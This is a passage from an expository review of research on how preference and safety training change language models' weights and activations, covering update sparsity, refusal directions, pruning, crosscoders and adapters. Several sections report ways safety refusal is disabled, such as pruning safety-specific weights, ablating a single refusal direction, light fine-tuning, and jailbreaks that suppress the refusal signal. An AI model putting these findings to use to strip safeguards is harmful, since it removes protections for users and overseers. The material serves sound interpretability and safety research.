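Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning or preference optimization. They treated a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. By this count, most weights had stayed where they were:

| Model | Training | Weights unchanged |
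|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO, another preference method | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 86.0% |

SFT, by contrast, left only 6 to 15 percent of the weights unchanged.

A sparse update can still change many weights. DPO changed 18.6 percent of the weights in the smaller Tulu model, or about 1.5 billion numbers. Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, and only the layer normalizations (short lists of numbers that rescale activations) stayed almost unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the rank of the updates in four models and found that it was 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the maximum possible.

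The contrast with SFT seems to come mainly from the training data. Developers usually run DPO on a model that has already been through SFT on similar answers, so the answers are already familiar to the model. When the answers were unfamiliar, DPO left only about 7 percent of the weights unchanged. When SFT used correct answers the model had written itself, 91 percent of the weights stayed unchanged in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One reason is that SFT's gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.95 therefore produces a tenth of the gradient of a token at 0.5.

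If most of the change happens in SFT, preference training may mostly adjust behavior the model has already learned. That would fit Reblitz-Richardson's finding that SFT rotated Olmo 3's moral directions and later stages left them there. But SFT also teaches a model to hold a conversation, follow instructions and write code, so the size of its update is a poor measure of how much of it concerns values.

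### Retraining only the weights that changed

Weights that are unchanged at the end of training might still matter during it, for example by moving and then returning to their original values. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by training a model normally and recording which weights ended up different. They then repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero at every step for all the other weights.

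The second model's weights matched the first's in 94.0 percent of cases for DPO and 90.5 percent for reinforcement learning on mathematics. The second models also scored slightly higher on average, with 41.9 against 40.3 on five tests of reasoning and science after DPO, and 72.2 against 69.8 on mathematics. The weights outside the changed set evidently contributed little.

The match between the weights is less striking than it sounds, because frozen weights match automatically. If training leaves 80 percent of the weights unchanged, an overall match of 94 percent means that only about 70 percent of the weights that could move agree (14 of the remaining 20 points). Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the two models are identical when differences up to 0.0001 are ignored. But at their learning rate of 0.0000005, a weight would have to move in the same direction for roughly 200 steps to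 change that much, so many weights may not have moved that far in either run.

The tests covered law-school questions, logic, science and mathematics, but not whether the two models refuse the same requests or are equally honest. A large difference in behavior is unlikely because the weights are so close, but this is an inference.

Separate training runs also tend to change some of the same weights. Two DPO runs that differed only in random seed shared about 60 percent of their changed weights, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. When the data and algorithm differed as well, 59 percent of one run's changed weights also changed in the other, compared with 23 percent expected by chance. Which weights change therefore depends partly on the starting model.

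### What rounding hides

Most developers store weights in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. The next number it can represent above 0.5 is about 0.5039, so a weight of 0.5 has to rise by about half that gap, or 0.002, before the stored value changes. In general, the threshold for a weight w is roughly |w|/256 (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*).

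A single step of reinforcement learning changes a weight by far less than this threshold. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that most weights in Qwen3-8B are between 0.001 and 0.1 in size, while most one-step changes are between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. Training software normally keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small changes add up. The bfloat16 version changes only when the total crosses the threshold. A weight of 0.02 that changes by 0.000001 per step needs about 78 steps in the same direction to cross it.

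Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, counted the same changes in several formats while they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Number format | Weights that changed between two updates |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| 16-bit with finer steps (FP16) | 2.4% |
| bfloat16 | 0.6% |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 0.07% |

Training had changed almost every weight, but most of the changes were too small to show up in the coarser formats. Hu and colleagues found the same high sparsity in bfloat16 in models of up to 671 billion parameters. These figures cover a short interval, so they are not comparable with counts over a whole training run, in which many more weights change enough to show up.

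Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that about 70 percent of the weights in one run stayed untouched throughout. But Miahi and Belilovsky measured the gradients directly and found that about 99 percent were nonzero at any given step. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the weight changes were no longer sparse when training used 32-bit numbers throughout.

The choice of tolerance also affects the counts. A weight of 0.001 can register a change of about 0.000004 in bfloat16, but it still counts as unchanged under a tolerance of 0.00001. When Mukherjee and colleagues used a much stricter tolerance, the share of weights counted as unchanged fell from 96.0 to 71.8 percent for the Eurus model and from 80.8 to 52.5 percent for a Mistral model trained on mathematics, but hardly changed for DeepSeek Math.

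Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the size of the weight. By their count, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 percent. They report that 53.8 percent of weights were unchanged in DeepScaleR 1.5B. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used the fixed tolerance, reports 77.4 percent for the same model. *Sparsity Curse* also lists an SFT model with 60 percent of its weights unchanged, so the contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning has exceptions.

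### A bias in where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding produces much of the apparent sparsity, and confirmed this by raising the learning rate, which made most of it vanish. But they argue that rounding only makes a real bias visible, since rounding alone would not explain why different runs change the same weights. They compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on different data. In a typical matrix, about 58 percent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43 percent expected by chance.

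Their explanation begins with the fact that in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers. Each step therefore changes its output probabilities only a little, which limits the change to the weights:

‖ΔW‖ ≤ about √(2K/μ)

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the size of the change to a matrix, K is the distance the output probabilities may move in one step, and μ measures how sensitive the output is to these weights. The structure the model gained in pretraining then shifts the change toward weights that affect the output less. SFT has no such limit, because its example answers can be far from anything the model would write.

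To test whether pretrained structure causes the overlap between runs, Zhu and colleagues rearranged the weights in two layers of a Qwen3 model without changing the model's output. The overlap fell to chance in these layers and stayed high in the others.

However, this experiment doesn't fully separate the bias from rounding. A small change is more likely to survive rounding when the weight is small, and runs from the same starting model have their small weights in the same places. Rearranging a layer moves or alters those weights too, so rounding alone might also lower the overlap. Zhu and colleagues found that changes fell on small weights more often than chance predicts.

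Measuring how far training rotates the main directions of the weight matrices gives better evidence than counting changed weights. Reinforcement learning rotated these directions much less than SFT did, even when both led to similar math scores. Zhu and colleagues saw equally small rotations in versions of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO and a related preference method.

These two Llama models learned mainly to follow instructions, and nearly all the other models in this dispute learned mathematics, coding or tool use. The results therefore describe how reinforcement learning changes weights in general and are not direct evidence about values. But since much of the apparent lack of change comes from rounding, the results do undermine one argument for the thin-control picture, that preference training must be superficial because it leaves most weights unchanged.

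### Full rank and the directions that matter

The finding that updates have nearly full rank also needs interpretation. Any weight update is a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes an input's component along the direction v, multiplies it by σ and outputs the result along the direction u. The parts are ordered from largest σ to smallest. The rank is the number of parts with a nonzero σ, however small. For example, a 2×2 matrix with 1 and 0.001 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank, although the second part accounts for only about a millionth of the sum of its squared entries.

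Rounding can raise the rank by itself. In a matrix with rows (0.6, 1.2) and (1.2, 2.4), the second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1. Rounding to whole numbers gives (1, 1) and (1, 2), which are not multiples of each other, so the rank becomes 2. The same could happen across the thousands of rows in a language model's matrices. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, a study of models that control robots, describes "high-rank noise from low-precision training" in some of its weights.

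Researchers can test which components of a training update matter by keeping some and discarding the rest. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for the part of each model where training had its main effect. On one benchmark, reinforcement learning had raised a robot model's score from 62.4 to 81.6. The model scored 81.2 with only the four largest components of each update, and 65.2 with everything except those four. The pattern was weaker on another benchmark, where training had raised the score from 75.6 to 84.8 and the model still reached 81.2 without the four largest components.

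In language models, a single part of each weight update may be enough to get most of the benefit of reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a test that keeps only the largest part of each update and scales it up to the size of the full update. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), models edited this way reason almost as well as fully trained ones, and adding more parts changes little. Zhu and colleagues also cite a report that reinforcement learning can match full training even when restricted to a rank-one update of each matrix.

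A weight update can have full rank even when a few directions produce most of the improvement. No one has shown this for honesty or consideration for others, which might need more directions than a skill with checkable answers.

Training can also reach the same result in many ways. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning from the same starting point, and found that their updates were nearly perpendicular in every layer. This is compatible with the overlap in the weights they change, because perpendicular updates can change the same weights, as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) do. If the same is true of alignment training, two equally well-behaved models could have quite different updates, and a search for the one place where training puts good behavior would fail.

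### A separate path for unsafe requests

The studies described so far measured weight updates without identifying which part of them concerns safety. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to identify it. Jain and colleagues invented an artificial language in which each input combines an operation with some material. Whether an input is unsafe depends on the combination, as in ordinary language, where designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both harmless but designing a bomb is not. They trained a small model on the language and then trained it to follow instructions. Finally, safety training taught it to answer every unsafe combination with the same "null" token.

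Jain and colleagues then examined how safety training had changed a matrix in each of the last two layers. The update strongly affected activations from unsafe inputs and barely affected those from safe ones, and a few directions in the update produced this difference. For example, if the update were a single term σuvᵀ, with u a unit vector, it would add σ(v·a)u to the output for an activation a. With σ = 2, the added vector would have length 1.2 for an unsafe input with v·a = 0.6 and 0.02 for a safe one with v·a = 0.01. The added vectors also pointed in directions that the original matrix hardly used, so unsafe inputs ended up in a separate cluster.

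To confirm that the update caused the refusals, the researchers added it in different amounts. Larger amounts moved the two clusters further apart. When they added more of it than training had, the model trained with the weakest safety method became more resistant to jailbreaks, with no loss of performance on safe inputs. Successful jailbreaks produced activations much like those of safe inputs, so the update barely affected them.

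On this evidence, safety training makes a small, separate change to how the model processes inputs it recognizes as unsafe, which is close to the thin-control picture. But the artificial task made a small update likely, because giving one fixed answer to every unsafe input requires little more than detecting such inputs, whereas tact or honesty requires a different answer each time. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters and a similarly separate update in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but they compared the pretrained model with the chat model, so the difference also includes learning to converse.

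Their account of jailbreaks also looks too simple for real chat models, because some jailbreaks in Zhao and colleagues' study suppressed only the refusal signal.

### Weights that refusal needs and other abilities do not

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied the finished model instead of the update. They estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models contributes to refusals and to ordinary answers. Then they removed weights that matter for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Removing less than 3 percent of the weights raised the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse from zero to over 90 percent. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix, instead of individual weights, also severely weakened refusal.

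Wei and colleagues could isolate the part of the weights specific to safety only after setting aside what the model needs for ordinary answers. When they removed just the direction that contributed most to refusals, average accuracy on six general tests fell from 0.58 to 0.38. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tests offer two options and three offer mostly four, so the model had lost practically all its measured ability. The model apparently needs that direction to write or understand anything at all.

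Wei and colleagues describe the loss of ability from the selective removals as mild, but they applied that description to any model that scored above 0.5. A fall from 0.58 to 0.50 would erase about 40 percent of the model's advantage over guessing. One of the best edits kept accuracy at 0.58 while the model stopped refusing 71 percent of harmful requests.

Probes on more than half of the model's attention heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95 percent accuracy. Yet removing the most informative heads disabled refusal less effectively than removing the selected weights. Many parts of the model thus contain information about harm, while refusal depends on a much smaller part.

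Weights other than those Wei and colleagues identified can also affect refusal. When the researchers continued training the 7-billion-parameter model on 100 harmless examples, it stopped refusing 94 percent of harmful requests. Freezing the two-thirds of weights most important for safety during this training lowered the figure only to 89 percent. Further training can apparently bypass the existing mechanism without altering it.

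*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) looks for the weights that produce harmful content rather than those that prevent it. Removing a small set of these weights made several models much less harmful, even under strong jailbreaks, and largely preserved their general abilities. Removing a random set of similar weights or the next most important set did not have this effect. The edited models also refused more harmless requests, including requests for financial advice, so the mechanism for producing harmful content was not fully separate from refusal.

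### The main directions of the alignment update

If a few directions in the weights serve safety alone, developers could protect them during later training. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether the largest parts of the alignment update serve safety alone in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. For each of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and ranked the directions of the difference by size.

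They then trained the aligned model further, once on mathematics problems and once on harmful answers. If U_k contains the k largest directions of the alignment update, the part of a new update ΔT that lies along them is

P_k ΔT, where P_k = U_k U_kᵀ

They added only this part to the aligned model and measured how much of the training's effect remained. If the main directions were specific to safety, restricting the new update to them should preserve the effect of harmful training but not the effect of training on mathematics.

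The table shows the share of the full effect that remained when Ponkshe and colleagues kept a quarter of the directions, and when they instead kept the same number of the update's directions, chosen at random. The shares are calculated from their scores.

| Model | Mathematics: main directions | Mathematics: random | Harmfulness: main directions | Harmfulness: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
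| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

The main directions generally strengthened both kinds of learning. They contained no larger a share of the new updates than random directions did, so the part of the updates in the main directions must have affected behavior more. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions have a strong effect on learning of any kind and do not encode safety.

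In the three largest models, the main directions had a clearer advantage over random ones for harmful learning than for mathematics. This could mean that the main directions have some special relevance to safety, or it could be an effect of coarse measurement. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B rose by only 0.07, so a difference of 0.01 appears as 14 percentage points in the table.

In a second test, Ponkshe and colleagues trained a model on one part harmful answers to four parts mathematics, then removed the portion of the update that lay along the main directions. This reduced both harmfulness and the gain in mathematics. Removing random directions instead reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and preserved more mathematical ability.

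The overlap between the main directions of the alignment and harmful-training updates was never the largest of those measured, even though the two kinds of training change the same behavior in opposite ways. In the aligned models, harmful training overlapped most with training on mathematics.

The alignment update makes it hard to isolate safety, because it also includes the other changes that turn a base model into a chatbot. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on base models that they had trained only on safe answers, and the results were similar. However, that training had not made the models very safe, so they may have had little safety mechanism to find. On a scale from 1 to 5, it lowered the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the official chat model scores 1.74.

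### How one direction can disable a full-rank update

Alignment training produces updates of nearly full rank, and their largest directions are not specific to safety. Arditi and colleagues stopped 13 models from refusing by deleting one direction in each. These findings are compatible because disabling a behavior can require deleting fewer directions than training used to install it.

As an edit of the weights, ablating the refusal direction r changes each matrix W that writes into the activations to

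W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

Removing the refusal direction r from a weight matrix W changes W by a rank-one matrix, regardless of what training did to W. If W is the sum of the base model's matrix W₀ and the alignment update ΔW, the part of the update that remains is ΔW − r(rᵀΔW), and its rank is at most one lower than that of ΔW. For a full-rank update in a model with 4,096 activations per token, at least 4,095 of the 4,096 directions remain.

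Suppose an update has the rows (2, 1, 0), (0, 3, 1) and (1, 0, 2), so its rank is 3. If the refusal signal is the first output, ablation replaces the first row with zeros and leaves the other two unchanged. The model no longer refuses, but all of the update's effects on the second and third outputs remain.

Training on thousands of examples may teach a real model to recognize many kinds of harmful request and change the weights in every layer. If all of these changes lead to refusal by raising the signal along r, deleting r disables them all. An update's high rank therefore doesn't protect it from ablation, and the ease of removing refusal isn't evidence that alignment training made only a small change.

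The formula also shows why ablation does not restore the base model. Ablation removes the update's contribution along r, but it also removes r(rᵀW₀), which came from pretraining. Losing this part could explain some of ablation's side effects. The rest of the update may hold the model's honesty and tact, or mostly its conversational format, and the formula cannot be used to tell which. None of the studies that searched the weights for safety tested this, since they measured refusal, harmful answers or general ability.

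Ponkshe and colleagues accept that one direction can control refusal in a particular model. They deny the stronger claim that a fixed set of directions encodes only safety and continues to do so after further training. Wei and colleagues' results are consistent with theirs for the largest directions, which in Llama 2 also carried general ability. The two groups disagree about the smaller directions.

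### Small directions that a ranking by size could miss

Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how much the weights changed along them, which may not match how much each direction affects refusal. Alignment training teaches a model much more than refusal. If refusal requires only a small change in the weights, its direction would rank below hundreds that affect style and format. This is an inference, but an experiment by Wei and colleagues gives it some support. They found a safety-specific part only when they ranked directions by their effect on refusals and then set aside those useful for other tasks.

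Even if the refusal direction ranked high, the test could miss it. In a matrix with 4,096 directions, a quarter is 1,024, and even the smallest selection Ponkshe and colleagues used, 1 percent, is 40. One direction that served only refusal would have little influence on an average over so many.

The same problem affects their comparison of activations, in which the activations for harmful and harmless prompts occupied largely the same space. They compared the directions along which activations vary most, and work on training checkpoints suggests that activations vary little along the refusal direction. Two groups of activations can spread out along the same 100 directions and still differ consistently along another.

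Researchers could check this by measuring how much of a known refusal direction, r, lies within the k largest directions of the alignment update, ‖P_k r‖². A random direction would score about k/4,096 in a model of this width. A score near that level would mean the ranking had missed refusal, while a much higher score would support Ponkshe and colleagues' view that safety shares its directions with everything else. Researchers could then remove only the part of a harmful update that lies along r and see whether the gain in mathematics remains.

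## Which layers and features preference training changes

The numbers in a weight update have little meaning on their own. Researchers can instead run a model on the same text before and after preference training and compare the activations. This can show which layers differ, and sometimes what the difference represents.

### Moving activations from one model to another

*Activation patching* between models copies activations from the trained version into the untrained one while both process the same text. If the untrained version then behaves more like the trained one, the copied activations carried something that training had changed. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, did this with Llama-3.2-1B and its Instruct version, using 80 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, Chaudhury measured how strongly the base model favored the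 better answer y⁺ over the worse one y⁻:

gap = log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)

Chaudhury then replaced the base model's activations at one layer with the Instruct model's, ran the remaining base layers, and recorded how much the gap grew. It grew most in the middle of the model and little in the early and late layers. A regression that predicted the gain from the distance between the two models' activations gave weight only to layer 8 of the 16 layers. At layer 9, replacing all the activations had an average effect of 160.3, and replacing only their four main directions had an effect of 161.6. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localized and low-rank, at least in this model.

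The evidence is thin, even for one small pair of models. The regression coefficient for layer 8 is negative (−0.18), so a larger difference between the models at that layer predicted a smaller gain. Chaudhury also gives two figures for the share of variation in the four directions, about 15 percent in the text and 0.986 in a table. If the higher figure is right, the directions contain nearly all the variation in the activations and would be expected to work as well as a full patch.

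The small effect in the late layers is also puzzling. If a patch replaces the whole output of the last layer, almost none of the base model's computation remains, so the result should be close to the Instruct model's own gap. A small effect there would mean that the Instruct model hardly favors the better answers more than the base model does. The large effect in the middle layers would then need another explanation, perhaps a mismatch between one model's early layers and the other's late ones. The gap also depends on answer length because it sums log probabilities over every token. A patch that made all text less probable would therefore widen the gap whenever the worse answer was longer.

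The comparison also doesn't isolate preference training, because the Instruct model differs from the base model by all the training its developer did after pretraining. Chaudhury describes that training as supervised fine-tuning in one place and as DPO in another.

### One direction or every neuron

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, place the change in the late layers instead. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO and measured how each prompt's activations had shifted at the final layer. Most of the shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average shift, and subtracting that average from the trained model's activations nearly restored the original behavior. In layers 22 to 30, one direction accounted for most of the change. They conclude that DPO teaches a model behavior rather than beliefs.

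Late layers don't reliably show where a change originates. A model computes its output from the last layer, so any change in what it writes has to appear there, even if it began much earlier. A shift with a cosine of 0.94 to the average shift also has a perpendicular component that is √(1 − 0.94²), or 34 percent, of its length, so shifts can still vary between prompts.

The claim about belief goes beyond the measurements, which covered output style, toxicity and agreement with preferred answers. Du and colleagues provide more direct evidence, though only about factual statements. Truth probes from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, applied to the Instruct version, came within four points of the accuracy of the Instruct version's own probes. The refusal direction carried over far less well. Ablating the base model's direction lowered the Instruct model's refusal rate only from 98 to 95 percent,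 while ablating the Instruct model's own direction lowered it to 1 percent.

A change along one direction can still involve the whole model. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested an earlier proposal that DPO makes models less abusive by quieting a few "toxic neurons". A neuron in this sense adds a fixed vector v to the activations, multiplied by a number m that depends on the input. Yang and colleagues trained four models with DPO, then took the 256 neurons in each whose vectors pointed most nearly along a toxicity direction. In the untrained model, they set only those neurons to their average levels after DPO:

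| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop from the 256 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16% |

The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. DPO hardly changed the neurons' vectors, which kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals, but it changed how active the neurons were. After DPO, between 52 and 58 percent of neurons contributed less toxicity and the others contributed more, so the improvement was the net effect of many opposing changes. When Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons that contributed less toxicity after DPO, Llama's toxicity fell to 0.278, a decrease equal to 85 percent of the full drop.

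DPO's effect in these models is therefore spread over nearly every neuron, yet much of it can be described by a single direction. Yang and colleagues reproduced Llama's score of 0.241 without any training, by adjusting neurons up or down according to their angle with the toxicity direction. But toxicity is a narrow target. The words closest to their toxicity directions are mostly obscenities, so a model could score well by using fewer of them.

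### Giving the changes names

Patching locates a change but does not identify its content. For that, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features, which people or language models label by looking at the text on which each feature is most active. A *crosscoder* extends the method to two models. It describes both with one list of feature strengths f but gives each model its own vectors d:

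h_base ≈ Σ f_j d_j(base)  and  h_chat ≈ Σ f_j d_j(chat)

Feature j seems to be represented only by the chat model if its vector is long there and has length zero in the base model, but this can be an artifact of how the crosscoder was trained. The usual training procedure penalizes long vectors, which can push the base model's vector to zero even when the feature is weakly present there. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that most of the "chat-only" features from a standard crosscoder were not specific to the chat model. They switched to a version that drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

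With that version, they compared the base and chat models of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer. Several features specific to the chat model respond to different grounds for refusal, such as dangerous instructions or stereotypes. Others are active when the user states something false, asks about the model's own feelings, tells a joke, or wants a text rewritten or kept to a certain length. These features cover a mix of safety, honesty and customer service.

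About 40 percent of these features are active mainly on the template tokens that mark whose turn it is to speak, which is also where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. To test how much these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations everywhere except the template tokens, where they used the chat model's own. This brought the output about as close to the normal chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the features they had ranked. The model apparently computes much of its assistant behavior just before it begins to answer.

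The crosscoder's dictionary misses much of the difference between the two models. Adding all its features closed 78 percent of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, but only 59 percent over whole answers, where adding the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to describe closed slightly more. Minder and colleagues also can't tell whether a chat-specific feature is new or an old one that has become active in new situations.

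The choice of crosscoder also affects which features researchers find. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares several designs on ten models that had each learned one narrow behavior. It reports that its own design found a relevant feature in all ten. Of two crosscoders of the kind that Minder and colleagues recommend, one found such a feature in five models and the other in four. If a crosscoder finds no feature for something, that is therefore weak evidence that training didn't change it.

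### Six training methods, similar scores

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with five other methods of preference training. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF, and GRPO is a variant that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't use a reference copy of the model. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary imitation of good answers, and KTO learns from single answers labeled good or bad.

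Sinha and colleagues applied each method to Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. They then gave the models pairs of better and worse answers to read, and trained probes at every layer to tell which was which. The preference signal was clearest in the early-middle or middle-late layers. The table shows how each method affected that signal, along with the models' average scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation in which another model grades the answers:

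| Method | Preference signal | Llama | Qwen | SmolLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (not applicable) | 6.33 | 7.35 | 4.84 |
| PPO | Little change | 6.23 | 7.37 | 4.94 |
| SimPO | Little change | 6.62 | 7.33 | 4.59 |
| GRPO | Clearer | 6.36 | 7.35 | 4.69 |
| KTO | Clearest | 6.31 | 7.28 | 4.70 |
| DPO | Less clear in Llama and Qwen | 6.45 | 7.39 | 4.70 |
| ORPO | Less clear in Llama and Qwen | 2.12 | 5.41 | 4.70 |

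DPO and KTO produced models that scored about the same but differed internally. Using a crosscoder, Sinha and colleagues found that both methods kept most of the original features. DPO changed the direction of many of them, while after KTO they could still be used to separate good answers from bad. ORPO instead weakened features, and in two of the models it also made the answers much worse. It did neither in SmolLM, so a method's effect depends on the model.

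Sinha and colleagues suggest that methods that work directly on the difference between two answers' probabilities blur the preference signal. However, SimPO works directly on this difference and left the signal unchanged. Their models had already been through alignment training, which may be why most scores barely moved. The experiment's training could alter only the attention matrices, so it could not directly change the weights of the neurons that Yang and colleagues studied.

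DPO made good and bad answers harder to tell apart from Llama's activations, yet Llama's conversation did not get worse. A value that becomes harder for a probe to detect has therefore not necessarily become weaker. Similar behavior in two models also does not show that they produce it in the same way.

### What lowers the preference loss

None of these comparisons shows which features a model has to change to satisfy the training objective. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, designed a form of preference training in which this is visible. They froze a chat model and its sparse autoencoder and trained only a small *adapter* at one layer. For each token, the adapter reads the activation x and chooses a short list v of features to strengthen or weaken:

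x′ = x + Dv

Here D is the autoencoder's dictionary, which turns the list of features back into activations. The adapter was trained on UltraFeedback, a large collection of better and worse answers, using the SimPO loss. This loss falls as the model's average probability per token for the better answer rises relative to that for the worse one.

Ferrao and colleagues had another language model sort the features by their written descriptions. "Style" features concern punctuation, lists, headings, code layout and length. "Alignment" features concern topics such as ethics, harm, honesty, flattery and refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, the adapter raised style features' share of the active features from 19 to about 50 percent and cut alignment features' share from 23 to 13 percent. The 9-billion-parameter model changed in the same way.

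A feature can be active often and still contribute nothing, so Ferrao and colleagues ran a causal test. They left the trained adapter in place but canceled its changes to one category of features at a time, then measured the loss again:

| Adapter changes canceled | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
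| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| All (no adapter) | 6.99 | 6.09 |

Canceling the changes to style features undid more than half of the smaller model's improvement, while canceling the changes to alignment features undid about 1 percent. Per feature, style mattered 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and between five and six times as much in the larger one. The sorting of features matched a human's only moderately for some categories. Under the least favorable assumption about false positives, the ratios fall to about 22 and 3.

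The results for the larger model are less one-sided. Canceling its alignment changes raised the loss by 0.21 when the style changes were left in place, but by 0.89 when those had already been canceled. The two kinds of feature can evidently compensate for each other, and testing them one at a time understates the effect of both. With both canceled, the larger model kept 55 percent of its improvement, so most of the improvement came from features in neither category.

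Ferrao and colleagues then trained adapters that could not change style features. The larger model's loss was nearly as low as before, at 2.62. The smaller model did worse, with a loss of 3.90, but its TruthfulQA score was 60.1, compared with 56.1 for the ordinary adapter. Changing style features seems to be the easiest way to lower the loss, though not the only way for the larger model.

This is roughly what one would expect from the DPO formula. Whatever the two answers in a pair have in common contributes little to the update, because its effects largely cancel. If both answers are honest and harmless but the preferred one is better organized, training mainly affects how the model organizes its answers. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki, 2026) attributes part of the sparsity of DPO's updates to this cancellation.

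### How far an adapter stands in for ordinary training

An adapter at one layer can change far less than full training, which can alter every layer and create features missing from the autoencoder's dictionary. Ferrao and colleagues show that the adapter's corrections are mathematically a restricted kind of low-rank weight update. Full training could therefore make the same corrections, but this result doesn't show that it would.

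The adapter's answers are the main reason for doubt. With the adapter, the larger model's win rate fell from 34.7 to 0.2 percent on a test in which a judge compares models' open-ended answers, and its score on school mathematics fell from 75.7 percent to zero. The smaller model, asked to name actors who started on Broadway, ran its words together and scattered formatting marks through the text. The loss could still fall because it measures the probabilities of answers already in the dataset, not the quality of what the model writes. Ordinary SimPO training gave the larger model a loss of 2.74 and a mathematics score of 77.8 percent, so it evidently lowered the loss less destructively. It may also have relied less on style, but nobody has run the equivalent test on it.

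The adapter reduces the loss more than a single fixed vector does. When Ferrao and colleagues added the same vector to every token of the smaller model, the loss fell from 6.99 to 5.39, about a third of the adapter's improvement. This suggests that preference training adjusts to the prompt rather than adding one fixed direction, although their vectors came from differences between good and bad answers, not from the average shift that Raina and colleagues measured.

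Both Gemma models had learned to refuse and to converse before the adapter's training began. The experiment therefore examines what a further round of general preference data rewards. It can't show that the original safety training was mostly about style. It also doesn't measure honesty separately, because the alignment category is so broad.

### Presentation mistaken for values

Even with these reservations, some of what "alignment training" changes is probably presentation. The chat-specific features in Gemma include ones for requested length as well as dangerous requests, the toxicity that DPO removed was largely in vocabulary, and much of the adapter's improvement came from layout.

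The survival of traits such as courtesy and tidy formatting is weak evidence about a model's values. A model that has lost refusal may still write courteous, well-organized answers even if only its presentation has survived. Conversely, further training on terse data could remove the courtesy and the headings without making the model more willing to deceive someone. Measures based on which answers a judge prefers are especially prone to this confusion, because a judge who likes tidy answers will record a loss of alignment when only the model's presentation has changed.

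Wording and values can't always be separated. When abliterated models used fewer words of uncertainty in Fafuła's stock experiment, their style may have changed, or they may have become less candid about their uncertainty. To tell these apart, researchers would need pairs of answers that match in length, layout and tone and differ only in honesty. Training Ferrao and colleagues' adapter on such pairs would also be a fairer test of honesty, since the adapter could no longer succeed mostly by changing style.

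## Values and refusal followed through the stages of training

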